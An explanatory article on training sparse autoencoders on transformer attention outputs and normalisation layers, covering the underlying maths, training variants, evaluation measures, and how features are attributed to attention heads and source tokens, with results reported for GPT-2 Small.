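# Sparse autoencoders on attention and normalisation layers

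## What is a sparse autoencoder, and where in a transformer can it be attached?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector the larger network computes, such as the 4,096 numbers a language model holds for one word at one stage of processing, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then read the texts in which a direction is active to try to work out what it stands for. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a trained network's algorithm from its weights and internal values.

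Most language models are transformers, which compute many vectors for each word before making a prediction. An SAE can be attached to any of these vectors. The usual choice is the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. SAEs can also be attached to the attention layers, which move information between words, and the normalisation layers, which rescale a vector before the next layer uses it. A fair number of studies have applied SAEs to attention outputs, but few have directly studied normalisation outputs.

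### One token's path through a block

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vector has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It then passes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Each of these sublayers computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it.

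The original transformer normalised the sum after each addition. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the opposite order, normalising before each sublayer, as the current standard, because the older arrangement makes training unstable. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, wrote out the newer block step by step. For the token at position $t$, it comes to this:

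$$
\begin{aligned}
a_t &= \mathrm{Norm}(x_t) \\
x'_t &= x_t + \mathrm{Attention}(a_1, \dots, a_t) \\
m_t &= \mathrm{Norm}(x'_t) \\
x''_t &= x'_t + \mathrm{MLP}(m_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual stream entering the block, and $x''_t$ is what the next block receives. The sublayers take normalised copies of the stream, $a_t$ and $m_t$, as input, but the block does not normalise the stream itself.

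Norm stands for one of two functions. For a single token's vector $x$ with coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's own $n$ coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ in training. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), leaves out the mean and the shift:

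$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

When every gain is one and there is no shift, LayerNorm turns the vector (4, 2, 0, 2) into (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), and RMSNorm turns it into (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82). GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

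The attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, twelve to a layer in GPT-2 Small. Each head has three learned matrices, which turn the normalised vectors into queries, keys and values:

$$q_t = W_Q a_t, \qquad k_s = W_K a_s, \qquad v_s = W_V a_s$$

The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one. A softmax then converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weights are the attention pattern $A$, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

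$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad z_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Queries and keys therefore settle which tokens a head draws on, and values settle what it takes from them. In GPT-2 Small each head's $z_t$ has 64 coordinates. Laid end to end, the twelve make a vector of 768, the joined head outputs. The output matrix $W_O$ maps that to the vector which the layer adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can just as well cut $W_O$ into a block per head and add up the pieces,

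$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z^h,$$

so it makes sense to speak of what a single head contributes. The phrase "attention output" can mean the vector on either side of $W_O$, and it's worth checking which one a paper has in mind.

The MLP multiplies $m_t$ by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each of its coordinates (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. After the last block, the model normalises once more and uses a final matrix to produce a probability for every possible next token. The model's loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token.

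Some models normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) analyses this arrangement under the name peri-LN. Google's Gemma 2 uses it, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of SAEs for that model family. The vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream in Gemma 2 is therefore the output of a normalisation layer.

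### Why single coordinates are hard to interpret

Reading these vectors one coordinate at a time mostly doesn't work. In the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a single MLP neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting those directions be only almost perpendicular. This causes interference, since a property that is present also registers slightly as others whose directions overlap with its own. If properties are rare, they seldom occur together, and a ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, can remove much of the interference.

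In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks that had to squeeze made-up properties into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five properties that were nearly always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, often starting with pairs that pointed exactly opposite ways. This shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but the researchers said it was very unclear how much carries over to real language models.

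Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by making activations so sparse that it was impossible, but they still got neurons that mixed unrelated things. They explain why with an example. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts the next token correctly there and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so mixing contexts gives a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

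### The autoencoder and its training

An SAE has one hidden layer. The encoder gives every feature a value, and the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that value and adds everything up:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder matrix, $\sigma$ is an activation function that sets most values to zero, and $M$ is much larger than the length of $x$. Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 features for 512 neurons. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) applies an SAE with 65,536 features to the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. "Feature" here means a learned unit with its direction, whether or not a person can interpret it.

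An SAE has many more feature directions than the vector has dimensions, so countless combinations of features add up to the same vector, and only requiring that few features be active narrows them down. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. An SAE's encoder approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Bricken and colleagues regard this weakness as partly an advantage, because a powerful iterative solver might find features that the language model, whose own layers are about as simple as the encoder, cannot use.

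Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

over a very large sample of activations (8 billion of them in Bricken and colleagues' case). The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Researchers mainly use three ways of enforcing that sparsity.

The oldest version combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each direction $d_i$ at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty simply by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate. But the L1 penalty depends on how large a value is, not only on whether it is nonzero, so it makes active values too small. Suppose one feature would reproduce an activation perfectly with the value $c$. Training minimises $(c - f)^2 + \lambda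 f$, which is lowest at $f = c - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ a true value of 5 comes out as 4.5. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured this shrinkage and largely removed it by determining whether a feature is on separately from estimating how strong it is.

TopK drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of active features in advance. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, and found that TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at equal sparsity. But every token gets the same number of active features, regardless of how much there is to describe.

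JumpReLU lets the number vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature $i$ a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and penalise the plain count of active features:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S(f) = \lVert f \rVert_0$$

If a feature's encoder score is 3 when it should be on and 0.4 when it should be off, a ReLU keeps the 0.4. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the 3 to 2.5, while a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 0 and 3. Training is difficult because the number of active features changes in jumps and is flat in between, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an artificial slope for scores within a narrow window around the threshold, and show that its average over a batch estimates the true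 gradient of the expected loss. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at least as well as TopK SAEs of equal sparsity.

### Measures of an SAE

L0 is the average number of features active per token. If three tokens activate 10, 20 and 30 features, L0 is 20. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs whose L0 ranges from 3 to 21 across the layers of GPT-2 Small.

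The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error one would make by always answering with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

If the average squared distance between the activations and their mean is 50, and the average squared distance between the activations and the SAE's reconstructions is 10, the FVU is 10/50 = 0.2.

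FVU takes no account of whether the missing part mattered to the model. For that, researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and record the loss. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale on which 0% is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros and 100% is as good as leaving it alone:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

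Rajamanoharan and colleagues report in the gated-SAE paper that zeroing the attention sublayer of layer 20 in Gemma-7B raises the loss from 2.5426 to 2.5726. An SAE there that raised the loss to 2.5486 would cause a fifth of that increase and score 80%. Zeroing the residual stream at the same layer raises the loss to 19.5891, so the same 0.006 increase would score 99.96% there. Because percentages from different sites aren't directly comparable, Lieberum and colleagues use the plain increase in loss, which they call delta loss, as their main measure.

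A dead feature is one that never activates over a large sample, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. They cite an SAE in which about 65% of the 34 million features were dead. In their own SAEs, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues had instead reinitialised dead features at intervals, pointing them toward activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

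### The possible sites

All of this applies wherever the vector $x$ comes from, but the choice of site determines what a feature can represent. The table shows how, using the notation of the block above.

| Site | Vector | What a feature there describes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $x_t$, $x'_t$ or $x''_t$ | information accumulated at this token by all layers so far |
| Normalisation output before attention | $a_t$ | what the heads read to form queries, keys and values |
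| Joined head outputs | $z_t$ for all heads, end to end | what the heads have gathered, before $W_O$ |
| Attention output after $W_O$ | $W_O z_t$ | what the attention layer writes to the residual stream |
| Normalisation output before the MLP | $m_t$ | what the MLP reads |
| MLP activations | the neurons | intermediate results inside the MLP |
| MLP output | $\mathrm{MLP}(m_t)$ | what the MLP writes to the residual stream |

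Suppose three SAEs in the same block each have a feature that is active on French text. The three directions may be closely related, but they support different conclusions about the model. The residual stream feature indicates that the information that the text is French is present at this token by this depth, but not which layer wrote it. The attention output feature indicates that this attention layer has just written it. The feature on the normalisation output that follows indicates that the information is part of the MLP's input, at the scale the MLP receives.

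The table's categories overlap slightly in models with a second normalisation at the end of each sublayer. Lieberum and colleagues take Gemma 2's MLP outputs after this closing RMSNorm, so those SAEs reconstruct activations that are both the output a sublayer adds to the residual stream and the output of a normalisation layer. Their attention SAEs use the concatenated head outputs, before $W_O$ and the closing RMSNorm.

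Transcoders are easy to confuse with SAEs on normalisation outputs because their encoders also read a normalisation output. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas a transcoder, such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's normalised input. A transcoder's reconstruction error therefore does not measure how well sparse features describe the normalised input.

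### From the MLP and the residual stream to other sites

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues began with MLP activations because the MLP's nonlinearity blocks an earlier approach. Two years before, Elhage and colleagues had analysed small transformers without MLPs, largely by multiplying out their weights. Bricken and colleagues also mentioned in passing that the same decomposition could apply to the residual stream, queries and keys, or head outputs.

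The residual stream soon became the default place to attach an SAE. *At the Edge of Understanding* calls it the main thoroughfare for information in the transformer, and a single SAE there covers the combined output of all earlier layers. But because those outputs are summed, the SAE can't show what each layer contributed, and tracing how a model arrived at a piece of information requires features for the separate steps. Kissane and colleagues turned to attention outputs because attention layers had remained hard to interpret, with many heads doing several unrelated jobs. Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, giving as their reason circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour from component to component. This took more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total.

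*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs on the joined head outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. It also includes transcoders that read the vector just after the RMSNorm in front of the MLP. Neither release includes an SAE that reconstructs that vector.

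## How are features of an attention layer learned and traced to heads and tokens?

An SAE learns features of an attention layer in much the same way as elsewhere, but researchers can then trace these features to particular heads and tokens. Once the attention pattern is known, the layer only weights vectors, maps them linearly and adds them up, so a feature's score splits into contributions from each head and token. Kissane and colleagues based their method on this property.

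### Training on the joined head outputs

Kissane and colleagues train one SAE per layer to reconstruct the joined outputs of that layer's attention heads. On GPT-2 Small they mostly follow the recipe of Bricken and colleagues, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Each time they reinitialise rarely active features, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value and raise it back over 1,000 steps.

Most of the GPT-2 Small SAEs have 24,576 features for 768 coordinates, or 32 per coordinate, but those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. They were trained on hundreds of millions to billions of activations from 128-token stretches of text. A buffer shuffles the activations, because those from neighbouring tokens are highly correlated and would otherwise end up in the same training step. Each of these SAEs took one night to train on a single GPU.

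Kissane and colleagues train the SAE on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the output matrix $W_O$ is applied. They join the heads because a feature may be a combination of several heads' outputs, which an SAE trained on one head could not represent.

### Attention head superposition

The idea that attention layers might spread features over heads comes from Anthropic's interpretability team. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed that an attention layer can hold more "attentional features", meaning relationships between pairs of tokens, than it has heads, much as a layer of neurons can hold more properties than it has neurons. This is called attention head superposition.

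The first toy model used skip-trigrams, rules such as "if token 0 came earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". Suppose a second rule is "if token 0 came earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A single head that looks back at token 0 can't follow both rules. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out that the head's OV circuit, the combined value and output matrices that determine what it copies, receives only the earlier token, so the head writes the same thing whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

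Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) showed that two heads can implement many of these rules without error. One head attends to the current token and always predicts its completion, such as 4 for token 1. The other attends to token 0 if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. The team was no longer sure that this was "superposition" in the strict sense of features as directions.

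The toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is closer to that strict sense. It starts from five true attentional features, each with its own attention pattern $A^i$ and OV matrix $W^i$, both very sparse. The target is what five separate heads would produce from a random residual stream $X$ (one row per token), followed by a ReLU. The model has only two heads. It receives the five patterns and learns a $2 \times 5$ matrix $M$, which mixes the patterns into two and the OV matrices into two. Multiplying this out gives the model's output before the ReLU:

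$$\sum_{h=1}^{2} \Big(\sum_i M_{hi} A^i\Big) X \Big(\sum_j M_{hj} W^j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A^i X W^j$$

Here $m_i$ is the $i$-th column of $M$, a point in the plane that records how feature $i$ is divided between the two heads. The terms with $i = j$ are needed to match the target. The others are interference, in which the model takes information from where feature $i$ attends and processes it as feature $j$ would. Interference vanishes only if all the columns are perpendicular to each other, which five directions in a plane cannot be. The problem has the same form as representing five properties in two dimensions, and when the team plotted the columns, their arrangement strongly resembled the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

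The result depended on sparse OV matrices. With dense ones, the team mostly saw no sign of superposition, probably because each mismatched term then disturbs the whole output. The model is also given its attention patterns and mixes them linearly, whereas a real head computes its pattern from queries and keys through a softmax. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting. It shows that the geometry is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is in language models.

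*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measured how unevenly activity is distributed over the twelve heads of each layer in a trained vision transformer. Activity was only slightly more uneven across real heads than across random groups of coordinates, and the difference was well within the variation between images. So several heads are usually active on one image. This supports joining the heads, but it doesn't prove that single features are spread across them, because several heads would also be active if each had its own separate features.

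### Weight-based head attribution

Stopping before $W_O$ makes it possible to see which heads a feature involves. In the joined vector every head has its own coordinates, so a decoder direction $d_i$ can be cut into one slice per head, $d_i = [d_i^1, \dots, d_i^H]$. After $W_O$, all the heads' contributions lie on top of one another in the same coordinates. Kissane and colleagues define a head's share in a feature as the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

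$$\text{share}_{i,h} = \frac{\lVert d_i^h \rVert_2}{\sum_{g=1}^{H} \lVert d_i^g \rVert_2}$$

In a layer with three heads, a feature's slices might have lengths 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7. (The squares add up to one because the feature's direction has length one.) The lengths add up to 11/7, so the heads' shares are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, or about 55%, 27% and 18%. The first head has the largest share, but the other two together account for nearly half.

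The shares depend only on the SAE's weights, so they can be computed for every feature without running text through the model. For each head, Kissane and colleagues sort the features by their share and read the top ten to get an idea of what the head does. They call this a rough heuristic. Ten features are a small sample, and choosing features that depend mostly on one head misses what several heads do together.

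The formula also leaves out the effect of $W_O$, which is applied next. Suppose head 1's block of $W_O$ shrinks its slice to a third of its length and the other two blocks leave lengths unchanged. The three heads then write vectors of length 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 to the residual stream, so head 2 contributes most to the feature. Applying each block to its slice before measuring would correct this.

### Direct feature attribution

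The shares are the same for every text. To find out where a feature's activity came from on a particular occasion, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution (DFA), which starts from the encoder. Before the ReLU, feature $i$ has the score $w_i \cdot z_t + b_i$, where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix, $z_t$ is the joined vector at token $t$ and $b_i$ is a constant. Cutting $w_i$ into slices as well turns the dot product into a sum over heads. Each head's result is in turn a weighted sum of value vectors, and putting that in gives

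$$w_i \cdot z_t + b_i = b_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\,\big(w_i^h \cdot v_s^h\big).$$

Every term belongs to one head and one source token. Adding up a head's terms gives DFA by head, and adding up a token's terms gives DFA by source token. Here is an invented case with two heads and the text "If so then", for a feature at "then":

| | "If" | "so" | "then" | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
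| Head 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Head 2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Token total | 2.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 2.5 |

With a constant of −1, the score is 1.5 and the feature is active. Nearly all of the score comes from "If", mostly through head 1. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) shows a real feature like this in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. It is active on "then", and DFA points to an "If" earlier in the sentence. The texts in which the feature is active would directly show only that it is active on "then".

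The split is exact for the score before the ReLU but not for the feature's final value. Without head 1's contribution of 2.0 in the example, the score would be −0.5, which the ReLU would turn into 0. The feature's value would therefore fall by 1.5, less than the 2.0 that DFA assigns to the head. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature stays active also depends on the scores of all the other features, which its DFA leaves out.

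The split also treats the attention pattern as fixed. Suppose a head gives weight 0.75 to one token and 0.25 to another, and their value vectors have dot products of 4 and 0 with the feature's encoder slice. The contributions are then 3 and 0. Masking the second token would make the softmax give all the weight to the first, raising its contribution to 4. The second token therefore lowers the score by drawing attention away from the first, even though its own contribution is 0. Friedman and colleagues found a feature for the ends of web addresses that is weaker when "twitter" occurs in the text, partly for this reason. DFA accounts for what a head moved, but explaining why the head attended to those tokens requires the queries and keys.

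### Tracing a feature through earlier layers

Kissane and colleagues extend DFA backwards through the model. A value vector is a linear function of the normalised residual stream at its token, and a second SAE can write that residual stream as a sum of features. Normalisation is the obstacle, since it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. They hold this number at the value it had on the text in question, which turns the normalisation at token $s$ into a fixed linear map $N_s$ plus a constant. Residual stream feature $j$, with value $f_j(x_s)$ and direction $d_j$, then contributes the following to attention feature $i$ through head $h$:

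$$A^h_{t,s}\; f_j(x_s)\; \big(w_i^h \cdot W_V^h N_s d_j\big)$$

The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding, its position vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. One can therefore identify which earlier layer contributed to feature $j$, express that layer's attention output in attention features, choose one of those features, and repeat the process from its token. This procedure is called recursive direct feature attribution.

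Kissane and colleagues demonstrate the tracing on the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", starting with a layer 10 feature at the last token. The source tokens that contribute most to this feature are "is" (0.52) and "friend" (0.31), while "Dave" contributes only 0.11. They then pick a residual stream feature at "is" that contributes 0.06. Its main sources are the layer 5 MLP (3.14) and attention layers 2 and 3 (2.61 and 2.21). They describe one of the attention layer 2 features as "I follow Dave". They conclude that the model routes information about Dave through "is" to the end of the text.

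This is one of several branches, and much of the computation lies outside it. At "is", the part of the residual stream that the SAE failed to reconstruct contributed 0.13, more than any single feature. The largest source of the chosen feature was an MLP, and the recursion can't go through MLPs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an MLP feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Fixing a normalisation factor freezes only one number per token, but no comparable shortcut for an MLP leaves the computation recognisable. Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders to get around this. The tool that Kissane and colleagues released only follows paths between attention layers.

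### One SAE per head

Training a separate SAE on each head means that every feature belongs to one head by construction, so it doesn't have to be traced to a head afterwards. Friedman and colleagues did this for every head in GPT-2 Small, otherwise following Kissane and colleagues. This suited their aim of expressing a feature's activity as rules about a single head's queries, keys and values. They leave for later work how single-head features combine into features of several heads. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* also trains SAEs on one head at a time, but on the head's query and key vectors. For one head in GPT-2 Small, only 800 of the 8,192 query features were alive.

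Anthropic's two-head solution for skip-trigrams shows that SAEs trained on each head separately can miss the rule the layer follows. An SAE on the first head would find "predict 4" whenever the current token is 1, and an SAE on the second would find "don't predict 4" whenever token 0 is missing. An SAE on the joined vector can have a feature for the rule itself, which applies exactly when the first head is active and the second is inactive.

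The most direct comparison of the two designs is in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It studies CLIP, a family of models that match images with text and can mistake a cat for a goose if the picture has the word "Goose" on it. To find the heads that read text, Liu, Ye and colleagues trained one encoder per head and a single encoder over the joined heads, with the same total number of features and the same data. Both versions are transcoders, which take the head outputs as input and predict the vector after $W_O$.

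The joint version reconstructed better in every layer. Its FVU was 0.068 to 0.094 in the smaller of two models, against 0.088 to 0.120 for separate encoders, and its error was about a fifth lower in both models. But its features were hard to assign to heads. A feature's leading head accounted for only 10% to 14% of it, compared with 6% to 8% by chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that attributing these features to heads is ill-posed. This spread across heads is expected under attention head superposition, but a joint dictionary could also produce it by merging separate behaviours that tend to occur in different heads at the same time.

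They then used the features to rank heads by how much suppressing each one would help against misleading text. One ranking is based on how similar the images that activate a feature are. Its correlation with the measured effects was higher with separate encoders (0.71 in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger one) than with the joint version (0.49 and 0.12). A second ranking is based on how strongly a feature depends on the parts of the image that contain text. Its correlation was almost the same for both versions (0.57 and 0.58 in the smaller model, 0.35 and 0.34 in the larger one). The benefit of separate encoders justifies their extra error for some ways of studying heads but not for others.

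*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) goes further by replacing the attention layer with thousands of small heads, rather than using the model's own heads as units of analysis. Each small head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. Each is meant to capture one interaction between features at different tokens, including interactions that the original layer spreads over several heads.

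### Training after the output matrix

Other researchers train the SAE on the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) do for Llama 3.1 8B in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Kissane and colleagues expected this vector to give the same features as the one before $W_O$, because the two differ only by a linear map, but they did not train SAEs after $W_O$ to check.

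The mathematics supports half of this expectation. Suppose an SAE writes the joined vector as $z = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$, where $e$ is its error. Applying the output matrix gives

$$W_O z = W_O b + \sum_i f_i\, W_O d_i + W_O e,$$

with the same features active at the same values, only along new directions. Every sparse description before $W_O$ therefore has a counterpart after it. If $W_O$ is invertible, the reverse holds too.

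An SAE trained before $W_O$ can learn different features from one trained after it, because the two minimise different errors. If $e$ is the reconstruction error before $W_O$, the squared error is $\lVert e \rVert^2$ before $W_O$ and $\lVert W_O e \rVert^2$ after it. Suppose an SAE has room for only one of two equally frequent features, the first with strength 1 along one axis and the second with strength 2 along another. Before $W_O$, leaving out the first gives a squared error of 1 and leaving out the second gives 4, so the SAE learns the second. If $W_O$ stretches the first axis by a factor of 4 and halves the second, the strengths become 4 and 1 and the squared errors become 16 and 1, so an SAE trained after $W_O$ learns the first feature.

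An L1 penalty adds to the difference because it shrinks each feature's strength by $\lambda/2$ and removes any feature weaker than that. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 0.4 before $W_O$ disappears. If $W_O$ triples the feature's length, its strength after $W_O$ is 1.2, and it survives at 0.7.

Training an SAE before $W_O$ is guaranteed to pose the same problem as training it after $W_O$ only if the matrix rotates vectors and scales all directions equally, which it doesn't do in real models. Wang and colleagues split the variance of the attention output along any direction into two factors: the variance that the heads supply and the amount by which $W_O$ stretches or shrinks it. The second factor varies so much across directions that $W_O$ compresses the output into fewer effective dimensions. An SAE trained before $W_O$ can therefore use features to represent differences that barely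 reach the residual stream. The choice of site should matter less with a very large dictionary and almost no reconstruction error, but in practice SAEs leave a noticeable part of the activation unexplained.

Features trained after $W_O$ can still be traced to heads and tokens, because the attention output is a sum over heads and a feature's score therefore splits exactly by head and by source token. However, the decoder direction can no longer be divided into slices by head, since it describes only the sum. The transcoders of Liu and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off, because their encoders read the heads separately while their error is measured on the vector added to the residual stream.

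## What have attention-output features revealed about attention layers?

The first extensive results come from SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on joined head outputs in 2024. They rated samples of features by hand, then used the features to form three hypotheses about GPT-2 Small: that most of its heads do several unrelated jobs, that two seemingly redundant heads differ in how much matching text they need, and that a signal in a well-known circuit depends on the word "and". They also ran experiments without an SAE for each hypothesis. Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend some of these findings to larger models, mostly with related methods.

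### Sparsity, accuracy and hand ratings

The table gives Kissane and colleagues' results for every layer of GPT-2 Small, with layers numbered from 0. It also covers one layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model that Neel Nanda built for interpretability research, and one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of features judged interpretable.

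| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
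| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

In most layers of GPT-2 Small, 15 to 21 active features recover between three quarters and nine tenths of the loss. These numbers partly reflect the target that Kissane and colleagues set, which was an L0 of about 20 with 80% of the loss recovered. They chose it because Bricken and colleagues had reached 79% with a similarly sparse SAE on MLP activations. The table therefore shows that attention outputs allow about the same trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered as MLP activations, but not how many features an attention layer really uses.

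Two of the researchers together rated 30 randomly chosen live features per layer. For each feature, they looked at the 20 texts that activated it most, some texts that activated it weakly, the source tokens and heads it drew on, and the next tokens it made more likely. They called a feature interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top texts and throughout the weaker ones. They expected mistakes in both directions, since a rater can be overconfident about a muddled feature or miss an abstract one. Because the two rated together, they did not measure how often independent raters would agree. The ratings also lack a comparison with a model that has random weights.

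On average, they judged 80% of the features in GPT-2 Small interpretable. They rated 30 features per layer, so most differences between layers could be due to chance, but the intervals for layers 0, 2 and 4 lie entirely above those for layers 8 and 11. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* later used a language model to score attention-output features from Pythia-160M, another small model, and also found lower scores in deeper layers. This could mean that deeper features are more mixed, or that the automated rater handles long-range dependencies badly.

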